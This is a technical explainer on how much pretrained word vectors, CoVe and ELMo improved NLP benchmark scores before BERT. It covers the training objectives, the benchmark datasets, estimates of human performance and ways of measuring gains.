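# Transfer learning before BERT: how much word vectors, CoVe, ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT each improved language understanding scores, 2013–2018

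## What did the tests measure, and what counts as closing the gap?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task or body of text and then reusing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on another. The first round of training is called pretraining. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers went from reusing a small part of a network to reusing nearly all of it. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) supplied word vectors, which represent each word as one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. CoVe (2017), taken from a network trained for machine translation, and ELMo (early 2018) supplied contextual vectors, which change with the sentence around the word. ULMFiT and OpenAI's GPT (both first half of 2018) carried over a whole language model, a network trained to predict words from the words around or before them. Google's BERT followed in October 2018, and Devlin,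 Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported new best results with it on eleven tasks.

Whether BERT was a single jump or the last of several steps depends partly on what each test measured, how well people do on it, and how one judges the size of a gain.

### The networks and the ways of reusing them

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each word, learned gates control how much old information the network keeps and how much new information it adds. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards through the text and another backwards, then joins their outputs.

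Attention lets a network draw on all the words of a passage at once, weighting each by its relevance to something else, such as a question. One of the baselines in *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) represents passage word *i* as a vector hᵢ and the question as a vector q. It gives each word a score hᵢᵀWq, where W is a learned matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢ that sum to one. The network then uses the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ.

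A Transformer stacks layers in which each word attends directly to other words in the same text, instead of processing the text word by word. GPT's Transformer lets a word attend only to the words before it, while BERT's lets it attend in both directions.

The most limited way to reuse pretrained parameters is to copy only the word vectors. A network's first layer is a table with one row of numbers for each word. A researcher fills this table from GloVe instead of at random, starts every later layer with random values, and trains on the task as usual. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) set up the neural baselines in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* this way, with 300 numbers per word, and adjusted the rows during training.

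Frozen features transfer more from pretraining than word vectors alone. The pretrained network processes each sentence with its parameters fixed, and a separate model takes its outputs as extra inputs. ELMo worked this way, so researchers still needed a network designed for each task.

In fine-tuning, the pretrained network itself becomes the task model, and training on the task's examples updates all its parameters. Few weights have to be learned from scratch. To sort sentence pairs into three classes, the larger BERT adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights to its roughly 340 million pretrained parameters.

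As early as 2015, Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM on SNLI, their new set of sentence pairs, and then continued training it on SICK, an older set of the same kind with only 4,500 training examples. The LSTM labelled 80.8% of SICK's test pairs correctly, against 71.3% for one trained on SICK alone. Before the further training it scored 46.7%, possibly because the two sets presented the labelling task to workers in slightly different ways. The comparison with the LSTM trained on SICK alone is close to a controlled one, in which two runs differ in a single component, but the researchers also retuned one setting and adjusted the starting learning rates.

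### The tests

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, and a system has to predict how favourable each one is. Rotten Tomatoes marks reviews only as "fresh" or "rotten". Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, found that too coarse and had three people rate every sentence, and every phrase inside it, on a sliding scale. "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" averaged 0.93 out of 1, and "Light, cute and forgettable" averaged 0.6, although both had been labelled positive. On a five-way scale, the first is very positive and the second is on the border between neutral and positive. Researchers use one version with all five classes, called SST-5, and another called SST-2, which drops the neutral sentences and has only positive and negative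 classes.

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, tests whether one sentence follows from another. Bowman and colleagues showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write three captions to pair with it, one definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A caption about a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts one about a man driving down a lonely road. A caption about two men smiling and one about two men laughing at cats on the floor form a neutral pair. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, 10,000 of them for testing, and a system that always gives the most common label scores 34.3%.

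Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI to move beyond the short, concrete sentences typical of photo captions. Its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. One pair combines "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with a statement from a speaker who enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy; the label is neutral, though one of the annotators chose entailment. Five genres appear in both the training and test data (the "matched" test set) and five only at test time ("mismatched"), so a system must also handle kinds of text that were not in its MultiNLI training data.

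SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. It has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a stretch of the text. For a paragraph explaining that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Exact match is the share of predictions that match a reference answer word for word, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and articles. If a system predicts "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", both predicted words are right, so precision is 1. They cover two of the reference's four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67, and exact match is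 zero. When a question has several references, the best match counts.

RACE contains 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. One passage is set when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A girl hands a letter back and tells the mailman that she has no money, but later explains that marks on the envelope had already given her the sender's news. One question is why she handed the letter back. "No money" is one of the four options, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter had to tell. Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers sort 500 questions by what was needed to answer them, and 59.2% required reasoning over one or more sentences. An earlier count by other researchers put the share for SQuAD at 20.5%.

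*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing tasks, including SST-2 and MultiNLI. Its score is their unweighted average, though some published averages leave out one troublesome task. WNLI, with 634 training pairs, therefore counts as much as MultiNLI, with 393,000.

### How well people score

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, which gave each pair five labels including its original author's. The label chosen by at least three of the five became the gold label, which counts as correct. Scoring excludes the roughly 2% of pairs with no such majority. Individual labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, and all five agreed on 58.3% of pairs. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.70 overall and 0.60 for neutral. Williams and colleagues followed the same procedure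 for MultiNLI and found nearly the same rates of gold-label matches and full agreement, 88.7% and 58.2%.

These figures measure agreement among the workers who labeled the data, not the scores of a new group taking the test. They overstate human accuracy because each worker's own vote helped decide the gold label. If a pair split three to two, removing one of the three majority votes would leave no majority. The figures are also too low to be an upper limit for systems, because a system could predict the majority's choice more reliably than a single worker does, especially after training on half a million examples labeled by such workers.

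Some of what a model learns from its training examples may have little to do with meaning. In MultiNLI's development set, 48% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs, and Williams and colleagues suspected that their baseline models were picking up on this. Bowman and colleagues wrote that SICK's 84% agreement "likely represents an approximate performance ceiling", but it is only a rough limit.

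Some disagreement over labels would remain however careful the annotators were. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific paired with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, and otherwise the pair is neutral. The caption task reduces this problem because both sentences describe one scene, but it does not eliminate it.

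The SQuAD estimate comes from a different procedure. Each test question had at least three human answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as the "human prediction" and scored it against the others. This gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8 F1 on the version 1.0 test set. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) list 82.3 and 91.2 for version 1.1, which most published scores use. They add that one person's answers "likely underestimate human accuracy". Most of the misses were differences over where a phrase begins and ends, as with the monsoon trough, and few were real disagreements about the answer. The human answer also has one fewer reference to match than a system's answer does.

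Estimates of human performance can depend heavily on the method used. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, almost ten points below the 90.5 that SQuAD's makers had. By mid-2018 some systems had beaten the human estimate on exact match, and BERT reached 93.2 F1, two points above the estimate, with an ensemble (several trained models whose predictions are combined).

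Estimates of human performance vary most for RACE. Crowdworkers answered 73.3% of questions correctly, and Lai and colleagues doubted that all of them had read carefully. Their much-quoted "ceiling" of 94.5% is the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score anyone achieved. *STARC* (2020) reported that readers in a laboratory scored 84.7%. It estimated the ceiling at 88.8%, counting each valid question as 1 and each faulty one as the chance of guessing correctly among the answers that readers thought right. The shortfall from 100% came mainly from poor questions. *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023) also found that a considerable number of RACE questions fail basic requirements for a reading comprehension test.

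The sentiment treebank's annotation record includes no figure for human accuracy. Socher and colleagues warned their raters that the task was "highly subjective", and the ratings did vary widely, with an average variance of 9.72 on a scale of 1 to 25. If that is the variance among people rating the same phrase, as it seems to be, the standard deviation is about three steps. Five equal classes would each be only five steps wide, so one person's rating would often fall in a neighboring class.

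### Three measures of a gain

A point is one percentage point of accuracy or F1, or one unit of an average score out of 100, as on GLUE.

points gained = new score − old score

Relative error reduction is the fraction of the remaining mistakes that a change removes.

relative error reduction = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

The share of the gap closed is the gain over a starting score, divided by the distance from that starting score to a human estimate rather than to 100. The starting score can be any score, as long as it is named, not only the one just before the change.

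share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (human estimate − starting score)

A system that improves from 82.3% to 87.7% on SNLI gains 5.4 points. Its error rate falls from 17.7% to 12.3%, so it makes 30.5% fewer mistakes (5.4 / 17.7). The share of the gap it closes depends on the starting score. The table keeps the gain at 5.4 points and uses three starting scores: the 82.3% just before the gain, the 77.6% of Bowman and colleagues' LSTM in 2015, and the 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

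| Reference score on SNLI | Start at 82.3 | Start at 77.6 | Start at 34.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.8 (one person's label matches the author's) | 154% | 66% | 10% |
| 89.0 (one person's label matches the gold label) | 81% | 47% | 10% |
| 91.2 (gold label matches the author's) | 61% | 40% | 9% |
| 100 (every gold label predicted) | 31% | 24% | 8% |

A share above 100% only means that the system scored above the reference, which was never an upper limit. The choice of starting score can mislead more, because it can make steady progress look like one large jump. For example, if scores go from 77.6 to 82.3 and then to 87.7, and the human estimate is 89.0, the two steps close 41% and 47% of the gap measured from 77.6. Measuring the second step from 82.3 instead raises its share to 81%. This inflates the share of whichever step comes last, which is often BERT.

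The share of the gap closed is also hard to compare between tests. ESIM, a network designed for entailment, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.2% on MultiNLI in Williams and colleagues' experiments, while human agreement was almost equal on the two. One more point would close 43% of the remaining gap on SNLI but 6% on MultiNLI. On RACE, the share depends on which estimate of human performance is used. The best model that Lai and colleagues tested scored 44.1%, and ten more points would close 34% of the gap to the crowdworkers, 25% of the gap to the laboratory readers, or 20% of the gap to the "ceiling".

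Measuring gains in points avoids all these choices, but it counts a one-point gain at 44% the same as a one-point gain at 88%. Relative error reduction corrects for that but assumes that 100% is achievable, which is very likely untrue on RACE. Small differences deserve caution under any of the three measures, since Bowman and colleagues saw their LSTM's accuracy shift by up to half a point from one evaluation to the next near the end of training.

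## How much did pretrained word vectors add?

Word vectors were the first parameters that researchers routinely transferred between tasks. The most direct way to measure their value is to train the same network twice on the same task, once starting from random word vectors and once from pretrained ones. On most tests, the network with pretrained vectors makes 20–40% fewer errors, but on five-class sentiment the reduction is less than 10%.

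### How word2vec and GloVe are trained

Both methods need only unlabeled text. They work because words with related meanings tend to appear near the same other words.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described the best-known form of Google's word2vec, called skip-gram with negative sampling. The program moves through a text and, at each word, tries to predict the words a few places before and after it. Every word has two vectors: v for when it stands at the centre, and u for when it appears as a neighbour. The probability that word b appears near word a is

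p(b | a) = exp(u_b · v_a) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_a)

and training raises the average logarithm of this probability over the whole text. The sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary, which can hold from 100,000 to 10 million words, so computing it for every neighbour would take far too long.

Negative sampling replaces the prediction with an easier task, telling real neighbours from random words. For each real pair (a, b), the program draws k random words n and adjusts the vectors to increase

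log σ(u_b · v_a) + Σ_n log σ(−u_n · v_a)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the vectors of real neighbours together, and the second pushes those of random words away. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words work well on small collections of text, and 2 to 5 can be enough on large ones. They draw each word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. They also skip many occurrences of very common words, since seeing "the" near "France" is much less informative than seeing "Paris" there. With their usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text is skipped about 97% of the time.

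Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from counts instead. They first record how often each word j appears within ten words of each word i, with a word d places away adding 1/d to the count Xᵢⱼ. Their example compares "ice" with "steam". The word "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish the two, the ratios are close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to encode these ratios:

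(w_ice − w_steam) · w̃_k = log [P(k | ice) / P(k | steam)]

Here w̃_k is a second vector for the word k, used when k is the neighbour. The right-hand side is about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and almost zero for "fashion". To get this behaviour for all words at once, GloVe fits every dot product to the logarithm of a count by minimising

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The numbers bᵢ and b̃ⱼ account for how common each word is overall. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more, so a pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03. Pairs that never occur together, which make up 75–95% of the table, get zero weight. After training, GloVe adds the two vectors for each word to make the one that researchers use.

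GloVe and skip-gram are closely related. Pennington and colleagues showed that skip-gram's original objective, which did not use negative sampling, can be rewritten as a weighted fit to the same word co-occurrence counts that GloVe uses.

Researchers copy the pretrained word vectors into the first layer of a task model, then either keep them fixed or adjust them during training on the task. Words without a pretrained vector usually start with a random one.

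### The same network with and without pretrained vectors

Pretrained word vectors improved scores even before word2vec. Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010), in *Word representations*, added them as features to strong existing systems for finding names and grammatical phrases in text, and accuracy rose on both tasks. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, pretrained word vectors on Wikipedia and Reuters news. Their network for finding names improved from 81.5 to 88.7 F1, close to the 89.3 of a benchmark system.

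*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) gave the first clear comparison of models with and without pretrained word vectors on sentence-level tests such as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Its network has one layer of 300 filters. Each filter is a set of weights that the network applies to every run of three, four or five consecutive words. The network keeps only the highest result, so each filter detects whether a certain kind of phrase occurs anywhere in the sentence. A final layer turns the 300 results into class probabilities.

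Kim ran this network with trainable random vectors, with fixed word2vec vectors, and with trainable word2vec vectors. The pretrained vectors came from word2vec's other form, continuous bag-of-words, which predicts a word from its neighbours. For each test, all three runs used the same data splits and the same starting values for the other layers. The last column gives the relative error reduction from using trainable word2vec vectors instead of random ones.

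| Test | Random | word2vec, fixed | word2vec, adjusted | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 26.0% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 5.5% |
| MR (film reviews, two classes) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 22.6% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 36.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 27.3% |
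| CR (product reviews) | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 22.3% |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinion) | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 36.7% |

Fixed vectors account for most of the gain on every dataset except SST-5, where they add only 0.5 points and training them further adds another 2.5. One likely reason is that word2vec groups words that appear in similar sentences, as "good" and "bad" often do. In Kim's fixed vectors, the nearest word to "bad" is "good". After training on SST-2, the four nearest are "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid".

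Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The 0.5-point difference on SST-5 amounts to 11 of 2,210 test sentences. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained Kim's network repeatedly, varying only the random elements of training. Accuracy ranged from 46.4% to 48.0% on SST-5 and from 85.0% to 85.9% on SST-2. Gains of four or five points on the two-class tests are much larger than this variation.

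Zhang and Wallace also tried word2vec with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, whose inputs were single words and pairs of adjacent words. Adding the average of each sentence's word vectors to these inputs raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.3% on SST-2 and from 37.9% to 43.2% on SST-5, but lowered it by 0.6 points on TREC. The gains on SST-2 and SST-5 show that word vectors can help without a neural network.

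Kim did not test entailment or reading comprehension. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Learned in Translation* while evaluating their own method, CoVe. They used the same network, a BiLSTM with attention, for all the classification tasks and a different one for SQuAD. Their results for random and GloVe vectors are validation scores, measured on data set aside for choosing settings, so they may differ slightly from test scores. SQuAD scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

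| Test | Training examples | Random | GloVe | Points gained | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56,400 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| SST-5 | 94,200 | 48.6 | 53.5 | 4.9 | 9.5% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 22,500 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 2.7 | 23.3% |
| TREC, 6 classes | 5,000 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 6.0 | 54.1% |
| TREC, 50 classes | 5,000 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 7.3 | 40.3% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 82.3 | 87.7 | 5.4 | 30.5% |
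| SQuAD | 87,600 | 65.4 | 76.0 | 10.6 | 30.6% |

The gain on SQuAD is about twice as many points as on SNLI, but the proportion of errors removed is almost the same because the SQuAD network started with a much lower score. The TREC figures are the least certain, since they come from only 452 validation questions.

### Was the random baseline a fair one?

Both comparisons could overstate the benefit of pretraining if their random baselines are weak. Kim tuned the settings once, on the SST-2 development data, and used them for every run. With random vectors, the SST-2 network has to learn about 16,000 vectors of 300 numbers, or nearly 5 million weights, and it might do better with settings tuned for it.

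The design of the rest of the network also matters a great deal. With random vectors, Kim's network scored 45.0% on SST-5, while other researchers had reported 37.4% for a network of essentially the same design. Kim attributed the 7.6-point difference to having more filters and several filter widths. Pretraining added 3.0 points to Kim's network, less than half as much.

McCann and colleagues kept the GloVe vectors fixed but don't state whether they also fixed the random ones. If they did, the random vectors could only tell words apart, and later layers had to learn what the words meant. Training the random vectors would then probably have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot on SQuAD and SNLI, which had plenty of training data.

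Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, compared random, GloVe and BERT vectors as fixed inputs. They addressed the tuning problem by trying seven learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) for each kind of vector and keeping the best. GloVe still beat random vectors on SST-2, by 4.8 points in a network of Kim's design and 3.1 in a BiLSTM, and on MultiNLI by 5.1 points.

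Kim updated the random vectors during training but didn't tune their settings separately, while Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate but kept the random vectors fixed. Doing both would probably close some of the gap with pretrained vectors. Still, the SST-2 estimates agree quite well, with pretrained vectors adding between 3.1 and 4.8 points across four networks from three research groups.

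Pretrained vectors did not help on every task, and an average over many tasks would hide the exceptions. In tests by Arora and colleagues, random vectors beat GloVe by 0.7 points on RTE, a small entailment dataset, and by 5.5 points on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

### Rare words and the amount of labelled data

A network that starts from random vectors can learn about a word only from labelled examples that contain it. Collobert and colleagues pointed out that this leaves few examples for most words, since the most common 15% of words made up about 90% of their *Wall Street Journal* text. When they trained only on labelled data, the words nearest to "France" included "persuade" and "blackstock". After pretraining on Wikipedia, the nearest were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany".

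Turian and colleagues made the same argument about words that never occur in the labelled data. If it is right, pretrained vectors should help most on text unlike the training set, and Pennington and colleagues' experiment on finding names in text fits that. They added GloVe vectors to a system that already used more than 400,000 hand-designed features and trained it on Reuters news. F1 rose by 2.9 points on other Reuters news (from 85.4 to 88.3), and by 5.5 points (from 77.4 to 82.9) and 8.8 points (from 73.4 to 82.2) on two collections from other sources.

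Arora and colleagues tested the idea more directly by splitting each validation set into two halves, one whose examples had more words missing from the training data and one whose examples had fewer. Random vectors trailed BERT by a wider margin on the half with more unseen words in all seven tasks they examined, while GloVe did so in only two.

Subtracting one set of gaps from the other shows that, in every task, GloVe's lead over random vectors was larger on the half with more unseen words. On SST-2 it was 5.1 points larger. GloVe's average lead there was 4.8 points, so it led by roughly 7 points on the sentences with more unseen words and 2 points on the others. By this estimate, about three quarters of the gain on SST-2 came from the half with more unseen words.

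Pretrained vectors help with words missing from the training data because they carry information about meaning, or at least about usage. If a network has never seen "lousy" in training, the pretrained vector for "lousy" helps only because it lies close to the vectors of words that the network has seen with labels, such as "terrible".

Pretrained vectors also have to cover the words in the dataset. Word2vec had vectors for 92% of Kim's SST-2 vocabulary. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016), a small replication of Kim's comparison, found that random vectors scored lower than pretrained ones in most cases, but word2vec lacked almost half the vocabulary of one of its datasets.

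The rare-word explanation implies that the gain should shrink as labelled data grows, because more words then appear often enough to learn from. Arora and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this, in which pretrained vectors act as a starting guess about each word and labelled data gradually overrides it. In the simplest case, with a single word, m noisy observations of it get a weight of

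k / (k + σ²/m)

where k is the uncertainty of the starting guess and σ² is the noise in each observation. If the two are equal, one observation gets half the weight, nine get 90% and 99 get 99%. With enough data the starting guess no longer matters, even if it was random. But m counts observations of that particular word, and for rare words it grows slowly however large the dataset is.

The experiments support this only in part. Arora and colleagues trained on five amounts of data, from 1/256 of each training set to the full set. Networks with random or GloVe vectors improved quickly with more data and often narrowed the gap to BERT. On a technology company's proprietary tasks, which had far more data, both kinds of network did about as well as BERT and sometimes slightly better, but the researchers reported those results only as anecdotes. They also cite a 2018 study of machine translation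 in which pretrained vectors helped more when training data was scarce, though not when it was extremely scarce.

On the public tests, the gain shows little sign of disappearing as training data grows. In McCann and colleagues' results, GloVe removed 30.5% of the errors on SNLI, with 550,000 training examples, and 23.3% on IMDb, with 22,500. These are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. If the random vectors were kept fixed during training, extra data also had less chance to make up for them. Zhang and Wallace thought learning word vectors from scratch might be best when training data is plentiful, but the evidence doesn't yet show that at half a million examples.

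### Why accounts that start in 2018 leave this step out

In 2017, McCann and colleagues called word2vec and GloVe "common initializations" for language models and task networks. Once nearly everyone started from pretrained vectors, researchers had little reason to keep reporting results with randomly initialized ones. They compared new methods with networks that already used GloVe, so the baseline scores included the gain from GloVe.

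SNLI appeared in 2015 and SQuAD in 2016, both after word2vec and GloVe, so these tests are also too new to show how scores changed when pretrained word vectors were introduced. The best published SNLI scores came from systems with pretrained vectors from the beginning. Even the LSTM that Bowman and colleagues published with SNLI, which scored 77.6%, started from GloVe vectors.

SST is older, but its record scores also understate the gain from pretrained vectors, for a different reason. Kim's best run on SST-2 used two copies of the word2vec vectors, one fixed and one adjusted in training, and scored 88.1%. This was 5.4 points above the same network with random vectors, but only 0.3 above the best earlier result that Kim listed, because more elaborate systems had already reached 87.8%. Pretrained vectors had let a simple network catch up with those systems.

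McCann and colleagues focused on how much adding CoVe improved scores over GloVe alone. On all seven tests, that gain was smaller than GloVe's gain over random vectors.

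## How much did CoVe and ELMo add by reading words in context?

Word2vec and GloVe give every word one vector, even if it has several meanings. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, lists "game", "players" and "football" among the words nearest to "play" in GloVe. The vector therefore leans towards sport even in a sentence about a Broadway play. A task network can use the surrounding words to work out the right meaning, but it has to learn how from labelled examples. CoVe and ELMo added a second vector for each word, produced by a pretrained network that had processed the whole sentence. Adding CoVe to GloVe removed between 2% and 23% of the errors on seven tests, and adding ELMo to strong task networks removed between 6% and 25% on six.

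Earlier attempts to go beyond word vectors mostly represented a whole sentence as one vector. *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) trained a recurrent network on novels to turn each sentence into a vector from which two other networks could generate the sentences before and after it. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) instead trained a BiLSTM encoder, InferSent, on SNLI's labelled sentence pairs. InferSent consistently beat skip-thought when simple classifiers for other tasks used their vectors as fixed inputs. A 2017 tagging model by Peters and colleagues was closer to ELMo because it kept a separate vector for every word, taken from the top layer of a language model. It scored 91.9 F1 at finding names in news text.

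### How CoVe works

McCann and colleagues took their encoder from machine translation. They reasoned that a translation system has to carry over everything in a sentence, and that far more labelled data exists for translation than for most language tasks. A system also needs the rest of the sentence to reliably translate a word with several meanings. For example, German uses *Theaterstück* for a play on stage and *Spielzug* for a play in sport.

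The English words first become GloVe vectors, which stay fixed. A two-layer BiLSTM, the encoder, then produces 600 numbers for each word, 300 from each direction. A second network, the decoder, writes the German sentence one word at a time. At step t it has a state d_t that summarizes the German words so far, and it uses attention to decide which English words matter for the next one:

α_t = softmax(H(W₁d_t + b₁))

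H holds the encoder's outputs, one row per English word, and W₁ and b₁ are learned. The decoder concatenates the weighted sum Hᵀα_t with d_t, passes the result through another layer, and computes a probability for every word in its German vocabulary. Training adjusts both networks to make the correct German words more probable. The decoder can draw on the encoder's output at every English word, so each output has to be useful, whereas skip-thought's decoders received only the encoder's final state.

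After training, McCann and colleagues discarded the decoder and froze the encoder. For any English text w, the contextual vectors are the encoder's outputs, and the task network receives them joined end to end with the GloVe vectors:

CoVe(w) = encoder(GloVe(w))

input = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

With CoVe, each word is represented by 900 numbers instead of 300. The rest of the task network stays the same, so the comparison is controlled.

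### What CoVe added to GloVe

McCann and colleagues trained three versions of the encoder, each on a different collection of English–German sentence pairs. The smallest had 30,000 pairs of photo captions, the next had about 210,000 pairs from TED talks, and the largest had about 7 million pairs from web pages, news and European Parliament proceedings. The table gives validation scores, which are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest. The last two columns compare the largest version with GloVe alone.

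| Test | GloVe alone | CoVe, 30,000 pairs | CoVe, 210,000 pairs | CoVe, 7 million pairs | Points gained | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 2.7 | 23.3% |
| SST-5 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| IMDb | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 0.6 | 6.7% |
| TREC, 6 classes | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 0.9 | 17.6% |
| TREC, 50 classes | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 1.3 | 12.0% |
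| SNLI | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| SQuAD | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 3.5 | 14.6% |

CoVe's average gain over the seven tests was 0.1 points when its encoder was trained on the smallest collection of text, 0.8 with the middle one and 1.5 with the largest. The encoder trained on the smallest collection lowered three of the scores, including SNLI's, although SNLI and that collection both consist of photo captions. McCann and colleagues did not test an untrained encoder, which would have shown whether 600 extra numbers per word help whatever they contain. The encoder trained on the smallest collection is a rough substitute, since it had the same size and design as the others. It added almost nothing, so most of the benefit probably comes from what the encoder learned.

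The collections differ in subject and style as well as size, so size alone may not explain the trend. Some gains are also tiny in absolute terms. The 0.9-point gain on the six-class TREC test is about four questions out of 452.

How much CoVe adds also depends on which features the network already uses. McCann and colleagues ran the same tests with character features, which represent a word by its groups of letters and so give some information about words that GloVe doesn't cover. They then added either CoVe or skip-thought vectors to this stronger baseline.

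| Test | GloVe + characters | With skip-thought | With CoVe | CoVe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 1.1 |
| SST-5 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 3.0 |
| IMDb | 91.3 | not tested | 92.1 | 0.8 |
| TREC, 6 classes | 94.7 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 1.1 |
| TREC, 50 classes | 89.8 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 1.4 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD | 78.1 | not tested | 79.9 | 1.8 |

On SQuAD, adding character features to GloVe raised F1 from 76.0 to 78.1 and reduced CoVe's gain from 3.5 points to 1.8, so CoVe and character features seem to supply some of the same information there. On SST-5, CoVe's gain was larger with character features, but only because they lowered the baseline by 1.3 points. CoVe and character features together added 1.7 points to the score with GloVe alone.

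Skip-thought vectors lowered the scores in all five of McCann and colleagues' tests. This doesn't show that predicting neighbouring sentences is a poor way to pretrain, because skip-thought also differs from CoVe in giving one vector per sentence rather than one per word, and in using 4,800 numbers per vector rather than 600. They found that the longer vectors made training less stable.

### How ELMo works

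ELMo replaced translation with language modelling, which needs only plain English text. It combines two language models. The forward model predicts each word from the words before it, so the probability it gives to a text of N words t₁ … t_N is

p(t₁, …, t_N) = Π_k p(t_k | t₁, …, t_{k−1})

The backward model does the same in reverse and predicts each word from the words after it. Peters and colleagues trained the two together by maximizing the sum of their log probabilities:

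Σ_k [ log p(t_k | t₁, …, t_{k−1}) + log p(t_k | t_{k+1}, …, t_N) ]

ELMo's forward and backward language models share the layer that turns words into vectors and the layer that turns vectors into predictions, but each has its own two LSTM layers. The word layer builds its vectors from characters, so ELMo can handle words that never appeared in its training text.

In "signed to do a Broadway play for Garson", the forward LSTMs process the sentence from its start through "play", and the backward LSTMs process it from its end back through "play". Joining their outputs gives a vector for "play" that reflects the context on both sides. Peters and colleagues searched for the occurrence of "play" with the closest vector to this one and found another sentence about the theatre. The same search for "a spectacular play" in a baseball sentence found another sentence about baseball.

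CoVe and the 2017 tagging model used only the top layer of their encoders. ELMo uses three layers, the character-based word vector h₀ and the outputs h₁ and h₂ of the two LSTM layers. For word k, it combines them as

ELMo_k = γ (s₀h_{k,0} + s₁h_{k,1} + s₂h_{k,2})

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the weighted sum. The task network learns these four numbers while ELMo's own parameters stay fixed, so the mixture of layers can differ by task. When Peters and colleagues left out γ and used only the top layer, the SNLI network scored well below its baseline.

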